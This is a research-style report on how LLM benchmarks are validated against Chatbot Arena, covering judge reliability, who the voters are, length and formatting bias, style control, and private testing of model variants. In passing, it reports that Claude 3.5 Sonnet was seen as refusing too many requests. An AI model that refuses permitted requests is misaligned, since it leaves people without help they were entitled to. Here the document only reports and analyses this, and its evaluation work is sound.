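Discriminant validity also applies within a benchmark. If a judge can tell correctness from style, its scores for the two should sometimes differ. A follow-up paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), reports running Arena-Hard with four other judges and finding rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. The judges may have scored all five criteria from one general impression. Models good at one thing may also have tended to be good at the rest, since the sample included both GPT-4 and a very small model from 2022.

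The team then used regression to test how well each judge's scores on the five criteria predicted its overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 87% to 91% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 when it gave no reasoning. A judge that followed its instructions should have left much less of the variation unexplained.

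Part of the DeepSeek result has a simpler explanation. The program failed to extract a score from some of that judge's replies (8% to 40%, depending on the set-up) and recorded each failure as "no preference". Also, none of the four judges was Arena-Hard's official judge.

When the team turned the verdicts into a ranking, almost all of the unexplained variation disappeared. They argue that Arena-Hard's aggregation hides the judges' inconsistency. The variation disappeared partly because averaging reduces random errors. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for style, and the final score doesn't show whether a model won on correctness or style.

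Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this by changing the definition of a good answer. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and it compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on the 500 coding and mathematics prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. It did so under Arena-Hard's own instructions and under instructions to put factual and technical accuracy first, even if the less accurate answer was more helpful.

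With the new instructions, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. Much of this was noise, since rerunning the same instructions changed the outcome on about 20%. The remaining 6.7 percentage points came from the new instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score fell only from 53.5 to 53.0, on a scale where 50 means the two models are equal.

An overall score can therefore stay the same while the judge applies a different standard to individual answers. GPT-4.1 may already have given accuracy the most weight on these technical prompts, in which case the new instructions would have had little effect. The result also covers only one pair of models. But it shows why a stable score, or a stable correlation with the Arena, is weak evidence of which qualities the judge rewards.

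### A judge's preference for its own family

Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. When GPT-4 Turbo was Arena-Hard's judge, Li and colleagues found that it ranked GPT models slightly higher on average than human voters did, and Claude models lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the difference.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a GPT-4o judge ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o first of the 23 models, although it was third on the Arena. In AlignEval, the version based on GPT-4o's choices put the same model second, and the version based on Claude's choices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. The models tested in AlignEval write no answers, so the judge can't be recognising its own prose. Models from one family may instead judge answers similarly.

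*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared five open-weight judges. After adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scoring scale, it found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A panel of three judges from one family therefore provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, although this result doesn't measure self-preference directly.

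Arena voters share an LLM judge's preference for long answers, but not its preference for models from its own family. This family preference therefore usually lowers the judge's correlation with the Arena, so it can't explain why the reported correlations are so high. Comparing the two rankings can reveal it.

### Shared prompts

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena visitors, so a model that is good at what those visitors ask about has an advantage in both rankings. Training on Arena data could increase that advantage. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested how much such training helps. Several of them work at Cohere, which has entered some of its own language models on the Arena.

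"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment with three fine-tuned copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the share of their training data that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

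| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on the Arena don't carry over to other tasks.

MMLU is a poor test of that claim because training on conversations may do little to raise a model's score on it, as Zheng and colleagues found with LLaMA-7B. We would therefore expect a flat MMLU score from almost any chat data. The experiment needed a fourth copy trained on conversations from somewhere other than the Arena, or a second set of chat prompts from another source. Without either, we can't tell whether the training taught the model what Arena visitors ask, how to write better chat answers, or a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

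Using this result against the Arena also involves circular reasoning. Singh and colleagues present it as evidence that developers can overfit to the Arena, but no Arena visitor voted on the three copies. Singh and colleagues rely on an LLM judge instead, and they justify their choice of prompts by citing Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with the Arena. That figure came from a different judge and anchor, with style control, on 20 publicly released models. We can't infer from it how voters would rank three versions of one small model.

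If voters had shared GPT-4o's preferences exactly, the improvement would have equaled about 200 points on the Arena's scale. That is about six times the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026, so even a small part of the gain could matter to a developer. The experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain with human voters.

Shared prompts are a less convincing explanation of the published correlations. Li and colleagues' filtered WildChat prompts, taken from ChatGPT conversations, produced rankings that agreed with Arena rankings almost as well as Arena-Hard's did, and far better than those from random samples of the Arena's own prompts. Choosing difficult prompts mattered much more than taking them from the Arena.

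Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums, including AskHistorians, and the ranking barely changed. This further weakens the case for shared prompts as an explanation for the agreement. But a judge that ranks models the same way on history questions as on programming problems may be responding more to general capability or style than to how well each answer deals with its subject.

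## Who votes on Chatbot Arena and what they ask

A benchmark that matches the Arena ranking reflects the tastes and interests of the people who vote there. The organisers have published a lot about what voters ask but very little about who they are. In an early check, voters chose the same answer as an expert in 73% to 83% of battles, but the models were so unequal that people choosing independently would have agreed almost as often. In 2026, an audit by the organisers found only a weak link between a model's popularity with voters and the accuracy of its factual claims.

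### The voters

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like to try the newest models, but they offered no survey data. The public vote log up to August 2024, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses, identifies voters only by a scrambled code derived from their network address. It records the language and length of each prompt, but not the voter's age, country, job or knowledge of the subject. Arena (2025) released the full text of 140,000 conversations, again without details about the voter or a reason for the vote.

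The log contains about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 addresses, an average of fewer than four per address. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed. These figures only approximate how votes are distributed among people, because one person can use several addresses and an office can share one.

Voters also became harder to please. For the same two unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, which is reassuring for a ranking.

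### The prompts

In January 2024, 77% of Arena conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By mid-2025, the English share had fallen to slightly more than half.

Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which held only 1% of them, and concluded that the prompts were diverse. But they counted Python games, SQL queries and C++ threading as three separate topics. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* uses broader groups and finds that about 28% of prompts concern software, 25% writing and literature, and 17% the sciences. (A prompt can belong to several groups.)

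Most prompts are short. In the January 2024 data, they averaged 95 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 70 words, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns.

Many prompts are also repeats. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about a quarter of the prompts closely resembled one from an earlier day. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeats were puzzles that people use to test new models, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Visitors often sent the same prompt to several pairs of models in one day.

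In 2024, the organisers began removing the most over-represented prompts after noticing that many first-time visitors typed little more than "hello" (LMSYS, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, 2024). These prompts probably had little effect on the ranking. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that about 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and that removing them did not significantly change its win rate.

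### How often voters agreed with experts

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and apparently another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. The study therefore measured the effect of careful checking more than that of specialist knowledge.

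The table shows how often two people chose the same answer. The chance figures are the agreement we would expect if each person had chosen GPT-4 Turbo as often as they did, but on battles picked at random. These figures are rough because they ignore ties.

| People compared | Llama 2 battles, observed | Llama 2 battles, by chance | GPT-3.5 battles, observed | GPT-3.5 battles, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
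| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The agreement between voters and experts that Chiang and colleagues describe as high was almost guaranteed, because GPT-4 Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. Expert 1 preferred it to Llama 2 in 89% of battles, so a voter who always chose GPT-4 Turbo would have matched that expert 89% of the time. The real voters matched the expert 73% of the time, about what chance would produce.

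Voters agreed with the experts on which model was better, which is enough to rank them. But voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in only 81% of battles, compared with 87% and 89% for the experts. On the Arena's scale, the voters' figure is a lead of about 255 points, and the experts' average is about 350. Voters' errors can shrink a real difference in this way, and they could hide one between closely matched models, which the study did not include.

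Chiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 judged the same small sample of battles, and in three of the four comparisons it agreed with an expert more often than the voters did.

Ordinary Arena data can't replace a study like this one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models, so researchers rarely have two votes on the same answers to compare.

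Chiang and colleagues also tested a program for detecting careless voters. They chose 25 people who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary voters. At its stricter setting, the program flagged only one of the ordinary voters, but it missed 12 of the 25 careless ones.

### What a voter can judge

Checking an answer usually takes longer than reading it. The Berkeley students needed several minutes per battle when the average Arena answer was only about 200 words long. A visitor who asked a question out of curiosity has little reason to spend that long checking the answers.

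An audit that Arena published in July 2026 measured how often answers contain factual errors. A program extracted 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. The average answer contained five claims that could be checked on the web, and 87% of all the claims were true, which works out to about two false claims for every three answers.

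Across models, the audit found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference, so a high Arena score is poor evidence of accuracy. This doesn't show that voters forgive errors they notice, since a less accurate model may be more helpful in other ways. Claims about law and government were the least accurate of any field, which is a concern for a company that wants a model to answer tax questions.

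Voters don't have to give a reason for their choice either, so we can't tell whether they rejected an answer for being wrong or for being dull. People can also notice the same things and still choose different answers. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared pairs of answers to 23 prompts. Two people chose the same overall winner only 62% of the time, but they agreed 92% of the time on which answer had more of a particular quality, such as detail or clarity. The researchers chose most of the prompts because LLM judges had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary prompts is probably higher. Still, the study suggests that much of the disagreement came from how people weighed the qualities.

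Some uses, such as unsafe requests, hardly appear in the data. In early 2024, a moderation program flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Even the votes on harmful requests may be a poor guide to safety, since someone who asks for dangerous instructions will probably prefer the model that provides them.

Private and workplace questions are probably underrepresented too. Under LMArena's *Privacy Policy*, outside AI companies may access and use personal information that visitors share, so visitors have good reason not to paste in a medical record or a client's contract. The average prompt is also only 70 words long, so few prompts can contain long documents. The size of this gap is unknown because questions that people decide not to send aren't recorded.

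### Two groups and two models

Even if every voter judged carefully, a single ranking might not describe what any particular group prefers. Suppose programmers cast 40% of the votes and people who want help with writing cast 60%. The programmers prefer model A to model B in 70% of battles, while the writers prefer A in only 40%. A wins 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 52% of all battles, and ranks first by about 14 rating points.

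But most of the votes came from writers, and writers should choose B. The 14-point lead describes neither group, since programmers' votes alone would put A ahead by 147 points and writers' votes alone would put B ahead by 70. A million more votes would make the 14-point estimate more precise, but no more useful to either group.

The order also depends on who visits the site. If the writers' share of the votes rose from 60% to 70%, while the models and people's preferences stayed the same, A would win only 49% of battles and B would rank first.

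Differences between tasks can be at least this large. Chiang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4's win rate was 97% on Python game programming but only 53% on movie recommendations. The overall gap between the two models would therefore depend heavily on how often visitors asked about each topic.

The site's design can also change the mix. Since a 2025 redesign, visitors can continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that receive the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of the votes in the 2025 data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

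### Categories, expert prompts and factuality

The organisers have responded mainly by publishing separate rankings for different kinds of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. In November 2025 they added eight occupational categories, including law and medicine, and a ranking for "expert" prompts. They also published a version of the ranking that gave the eight occupational categories equal weight.

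The choice of ranking can greatly change a model's position. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked seventh when the eight fields had equal weight, but it was not in the top 30 on expert prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from sixth to 28th.

LMArena used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify prompts as expert or not from their text alone, based on whether the wording and reasoning suggested expertise. 5.5% of prompts qualified. The category is therefore a more reliable guide to the question than to the voter. One published example is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. A student who needs this explanation could easily ask for it but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

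Expert prompts separate strong models more clearly. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts. As with separability on a benchmark, a wider spread doesn't prove that the models are ranked correctly.

To check its expert ranking, LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, and found the two largely consistent. Five models appeared in both, but LMArena did not know whether OpenAI had tested Claude Opus 4.1 with or without extended reasoning. The rankings disagree on one of the ten pairs of models if OpenAI tested it with extended reasoning, and on three if it did not.

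Smaller categories also have wider margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the expert ranking with 1,501 points (±26), and Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 1,484 (±17), so the votes did not show which was better.

A ranking could in principle be specific to a single prompt. The closest product is Max, launched in February 2026, which uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well (Arena, 2026). This helps people who want an answer, but developers checking a benchmark still need a published ranking to compare it with.

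The factuality audit addresses a different problem, that voters in any category may miss errors. In July 2026 the organisers made it an optional adjustment to the ranking. For each audited battle, a program compares the two answers by the average probability that their claims are true. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats one whose claims are false overall.

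The program then looks for one set of Bradley-Terry strengths that fits both the votes and these factuality results. Apart from a small technical penalty, it minimises:

(1 − w) × misfit to the human votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

Here w is the weight given to factuality, 25% by default. As w increases, most of the voters' favourite models lose points. OpenAI's GPT models and Grok models generally rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models stay level or fall.

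The organisers can't determine from the data how much accuracy should count relative to popularity, so the 25% is their judgment about what users need. The adjusted ranking also depends partly on AI fact-checkers, so an LLM-judge benchmark that matched it would partly be matching the judgments of other AI systems. This makes the adjusted ranking less useful as an independent human standard.

### Other rankings based on human votes

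If the Arena measured a general human preference, other groups of voters should rank the same models in a similar order. The French government runs a comparable site, compar:IA. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) lists both sites as sources of human votes. French made up less than 2% of Arena conversations in January 2024, so French speakers' preferences had almost no effect on the Arena's overall ranking. The two sites could therefore rank models differently even if each ranking accurately reflected the preferences of that site's visitors.

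SEAL Showdown is a ranking by the data-labelling company Scale AI, which occasionally invites users of its chat application to compare two answers during a normal conversation. Users can skip the comparison. Scale Labs calls these users annotators and takes their professions from their résumés, so they aren't a random sample of the public either, but Scale has information about its voters that the Arena lacks. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 of these comparisons and found that a user's profession strongly affected which models they preferred.

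Ten models appear in both the Arena's equal-weight ranking from November 2025 and the ranking Scale AI displayed in March 2026. The table shows their places in each full ranking and on the Arena's expert prompts.

| Model | Arena, eight fields weighted equally | Arena, expert prompts | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended reasoning | 2 | 2 | 14 |
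| o3 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | Below 30 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 3 | 6 |

The Arena's equal-weight ranking and SEAL Showdown order 19 of the 45 model pairs the same way and 22 the opposite way, and the other four are tied on Showdown. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about zero. Showdown agrees better with the Arena's expert ranking, with 28 pairs in the same order and 13 in the opposite order.

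This is a hard test because the ten models spanned only 40 points on the Arena's equal-weight ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a 33-point margin of error. Excluding that model leaves 18 pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, which is still weak agreement. The two companies may also have run some models with different settings, and the rankings are four months apart.

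Still, the order of these ten models depended heavily on whose votes the ranking used. No benchmark could have matched both groups of voters well, because when two rankings have a correlation of zero, a third can't have a Spearman correlation above about 0.7 with both.

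## How length and formatting affect votes, and what style control corrects

Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers. By the organisers' 2024 estimates, a model whose answers are usually twice as long as its opponents' could gain about 40 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Style control removes this advantage from the scores, but it may also remove some credit for useful content. It also changes enough models' ranks that a benchmark's correlation with the Arena depends on which version of the ranking its designers used.

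Chatbot Arena's organisers looked into style after GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard in summer 2024, while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests. The style control that followed corrects for formatting but not for refusals.

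### The regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each of four features of the answers:

P(A beats B) = logistic[ (β_A − β_B) + γ₁·z_length + γ₂·z_lists + γ₃·z_headers + γ₄·z_bold ]

The β terms are the models' strengths. Each z measures how much the two answers in a battle differ on one feature, and the matching γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The program estimates every β and γ together from the votes, then ranks the models by β alone. Multiplying β or γ by 400/ln 10 (about 174) converts it to Arena points.

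To calculate z_length, the program divides the difference in length by the total length of the two answers:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Style control divides the difference in token count between two answers by their combined length, so the same gap counts for less when the answers are long. A 20-token gap gives one third for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Style control then standardises the result to give z, where one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. The other three features are calculated the same way from counts of list items, headers and bold text.

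| Feature | Coefficient (γ) | Arena points per standard deviation | Coefficient with no length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. The last column gives a reason to interpret the smaller coefficients cautiously. Long answers usually contain more formatting, so when the regression has no length term, the coefficients for lists and bold text include some of the effect of length.

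Suppose models A and B have the same estimated strength and format their answers the same way, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 300. The relative difference is 300/900, or one third. LMSYS's post does not give the standard deviation, so this example assumes it is also one third, which makes z_length 1. The predicted win rate for A is logistic(0.249), or 56%. (It would be 58% with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 55% with 0.4.) If A's answers were twice as long in every battle, a regression without a length term would attribute the extra wins to strength and put A 43 points ahead of an equally strong model.

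### Which models rose and fell

The table shows the Arena ranks of seven models before and after each correction. Five models tied for sixth place in the overall ranking.

| Model | Overall, no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
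| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell the most, and the older Claude 3 Opus gained six places. LMSYS also described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it ranked sixth overall before and after style control.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it two, even though the formatting coefficients are much smaller than the length coefficient. This is partly because the formatting coefficients capture some of the effect of length when the regression omits length. A model's movement also depends on how unusual its style is and how many other models have similar scores, so a small coefficient can greatly change the rank of a model that puts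 lists in nearly every answer.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's organisers tested whether a friendly tone also wins votes (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive, then added these categories and an emoji count to the regression.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Much of that advantage probably came from other differences, because the win rates do not account for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. A regression that included both gave tone small coefficients (0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative), compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004).

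The correction still moved Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Tone is also harder to separate from content than list items are. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is right, and it would be hard to correct the user without some negativity, but a control for tone treats that negativity as style.

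### Other sites and other kinds of chat

The style coefficients vary with the kind of task. In August 2025 Arena returned its leaderboard for web-search models to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, explaining that style affected votes differently there. For chats about images, *VisionArena* (2024) reports that style heavily affected the ranking for captions, and adds a term for how specific each answer is.

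*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French site compar:IA, which employs Zilinskas. With controls only for formatting, bold text had the strongest association with winning, and one standard deviation more of it went with 19% higher odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). In the adjusted ranking, Mistral Large dropped from third place to 24th and Mistral Medium from second to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

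They then added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary to the regression. The association for bold text shrank to 11%. The association was 8% for length and 17% for varied vocabulary, which the Arena's correction does not measure. With all these features included, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places from their original rank.

Zilinskas and colleagues measure differences on a different scale from the Arena's, so their percentages are not directly comparable with LMSYS's coefficients. Their results do show that the choice of features has large effects. Controlling for the longer list moved many more models than controlling for formatting alone, but the regression predicted the winner only slightly more often, in 64.2% of battles rather than 63.5%.

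Estimates from small samples are much less stable. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chat assistant, then asked people to compare the assistants in blind battles. The length coefficient rose from 0.17 in the first round of votes to 0.39 in the second, after the agents had trained their models further, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. Each round had roughly a thousand votes, so the intervals were wide.

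### Length can carry content

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational. It found that longer answers win more often, but it did not test whether lengthening an answer changes the votes. An answer to a reasoning problem may be long because it shows the working, and voters may prefer it because the working helps. The regression would attribute part of that preference to length and exclude it from the model's score.

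One of Huang and colleagues' models shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced an assistant whose median answer was 61 tokens. Even with style control, the assistant finished last of the ten, 207 points behind a reference model NVIDIA had trained from the same base. The agent then received the votes on its model and three more days to improve it. The median answer grew to 508 tokens and the style-controlled gap shrank to 35 points, although the model's benchmark results hardly changed.

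If style control had removed the whole advantage of length and the content was no better, the gap should have stayed about the same. The short answers may have left out things people needed, in which case the longer ones deserved their higher score. Or a single coefficient may correct too little when one answer is eight times as long as another. The second round also had different questions and votes, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

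Refusals create an error in the other direction. Suppose a model declines a request in 30 tokens and its opponent answers it in 600. If the standard deviation is one third, as assumed above, the regression treats the refusal's shortness as a handicap of about 117 points. It predicts that the refusing model would win only 34% of such battles against an equally strong opponent, so a loss lowers its rating less than it otherwise would. But the voter probably rejected the response because it was a refusal, and a longer refusal might have lost just as badly. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature but did not include them in the first version. Some of Claude's rise in rank could therefore be compensation for refusing, though the published results do not show how much.

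### Why a regression on votes need not give the causal effect

Style differs systematically between models. If one model always writes long answers with many headers and also gives better advice, we can't tell from its votes alone how many wins came from its style and how many from its advice. The regression therefore includes a separate strength term for each model. Zilinskas and colleagues explain that the style coefficients then describe what remains after accounting for stable differences between models. These coefficients depend largely on battles in which an answer is longer or shorter than usual for the model that wrote it.

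The program then uses those coefficients to correct for stable differences between models, which may not affect votes by the same amount as variation among one model's answers. A short answer from a model that usually writes long ones may be a refusal, a misunderstanding or the result of an error. If a model's answers are always short, its developers may have trained it to be concise. Voters could dislike the first kind of brevity and not mind the second, but the regression applies one coefficient to both. It also assumes that extra length helps every model equally, whereas AlpacaEval's length correction estimates a separate effect for each model.

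The Arena could avoid much of this with an experiment that randomly shows some visitors a model's normal answer and others a shorter version with the same content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, but the analysis of tone eight months later was again observational. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji took a related approach. They deliberately wrote faults into answers and had crowd workers, experts and LLMs judge them. They report a concerning bias in how the judges rated answers with factual errors. Because the researchers chose the faults, a model's usual habits could not explain the result.

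Rewriting is also an imperfect solution, because a shorter version rarely keeps everything. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly open to interpretation. For example, a numbered list may add little to an answer about the causes of a war but be the most useful part of an answer about assembling a bed.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings the ranking closer to independent measures of ability, and found no evidence that their adjusted rankings measured capability better than the original one. Style control clearly changes what the ranking measures, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes the ranking a purer measure of substance.

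### Which ranking a benchmark should match

Style control began as an option. A copy of the leaderboard stored on Hugging Face in April 2025 still lists the ordinary rank first and the style-controlled rank second, with Grok 3 at first and third respectively. According to Huang and colleagues, style control became the default view in May 2025. (The "raw rank" on today's leaderboard is unrelated. Arena uses the term for a rank without ties. Here, the raw ranking means the one without style control.)

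The choice between raw and style-controlled rankings can matter more than the differences between competing benchmarks. For the 20 models in LMSYS's overall table, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.76, so a benchmark that reproduced the raw order perfectly would look mediocre against the style-controlled one. Grok-2 mini's fall under style control accounts for about two fifths of the squared rank differences, and the correlation would be higher over a wider range of models. On compar:IA, with 116 models, the correlation between the original and fully adjusted rankings was 0.915.

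Liu and colleagues re-tested 23 models. Replacing the raw ranking with the style-controlled one lowered the correlation with Arena-Hard by about 0.03 and with length-controlled AlpacaEval by about 0.07, but raised the correlation with MixEval, which mostly uses answer keys, by about 0.09. We would expect this if style affects LLM judges' scores in some of the same ways it affects votes, but doesn't affect scoring by answer key.

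Huang and colleagues' data fit the same pattern. Against the raw human ratings in their first round, the Spearman correlation was 0.85 for Arena-Hard 2.0 and 0.95 for WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. When recalculated from the published scores with the style-controlled ratings, the correlations fall to about 0.69 and 0.88. The correlation for a summary of 12 benchmarks, nine of which use no LLM judge, hardly changed (0.73 raw and 0.72 style-controlled). With only ten models, these differences could easily be due to chance, but together with MixEval's result they suggest that LLM-judge benchmarks agree somewhat better with raw human ratings than with style-controlled ones.

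Designers can also apply style control to their own benchmark, which makes its scores more comparable to the Arena's style-controlled ranking, but this does not reliably raise the correlation. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), another automatic benchmark, reports better agreement with that ranking after controlling for all four features. Arena-Hard's correlation fell slightly when Liu and colleagues used its style-controlled scores.

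Whether to use the raw or the style-controlled ranking as the reference depends on the purpose. Huang and colleagues' second round included NVIDIA's model and the assistant that the agent GPT-6 Astra had trained. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. Without it, NVIDIA's model led by 93 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 63%. In an extra round of 65 direct battles, NVIDIA's model won 39 and lost 18. A company that wants to know which assistant its customers will prefer should use the raw ranking, since customers will see the answers with their style included. A researcher who wants to know whether training improved the content of a model's answers has more reason to use the style-controlled ranking, though the doubts about refusals and useful length still apply.

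Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and style-controlled rankings side by side, and benchmark designers could likewise report their correlation with each. AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation and the 94.1% agreement that LMSYS first reported for Arena-Hard were measured against the raw ranking, because the Arena had no style-controlled ranking until August 2024. The raw ranking has not been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

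## Private testing and selective publication of scores

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under aliases and release only the one that scores highest. The winner's score is too high on average, because part of its lead over the other versions was luck. The excess is probably about 10 to 20 points when the model launches, and it shrinks as new votes come in. An excess of that size can reorder the top of the leaderboard, but it is too small to affect a benchmark's correlation with the Arena across a wide range of models.

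### How researchers found the private variants

Most of the public evidence comes from "The Leaderboard Illusion", in which Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena's published records apparently leave out battles with private variants, so the team also collected 5,864 battles itself between January and March 2025.

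A script visited the site about 150 times a day and asked both anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. If a model with an alias such as "kronus" replied "Llama, trained by Meta", the team counted it as one of Meta's private variants. The Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ranking. As a precaution, the script also asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

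The team found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and 4 from Cohere. Meta's 27 all appeared in March, just before it released Llama 4. A smaller sample from the Arena's leaderboard for image questions added another 16 from Meta. The team found none from academic laboratories.

These counts rely on how the models identified themselves, which can be wrong. Some of the organisers' own experimental systems identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models, and another company's fine-tuned copy of Llama might well name Meta. The counts may also be too low, because the team could not identify the developers of 14 more aliases. Seventeen of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves at least ten times, but seven with the alias "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total, so those seven may have appeared rarely and collected few votes.

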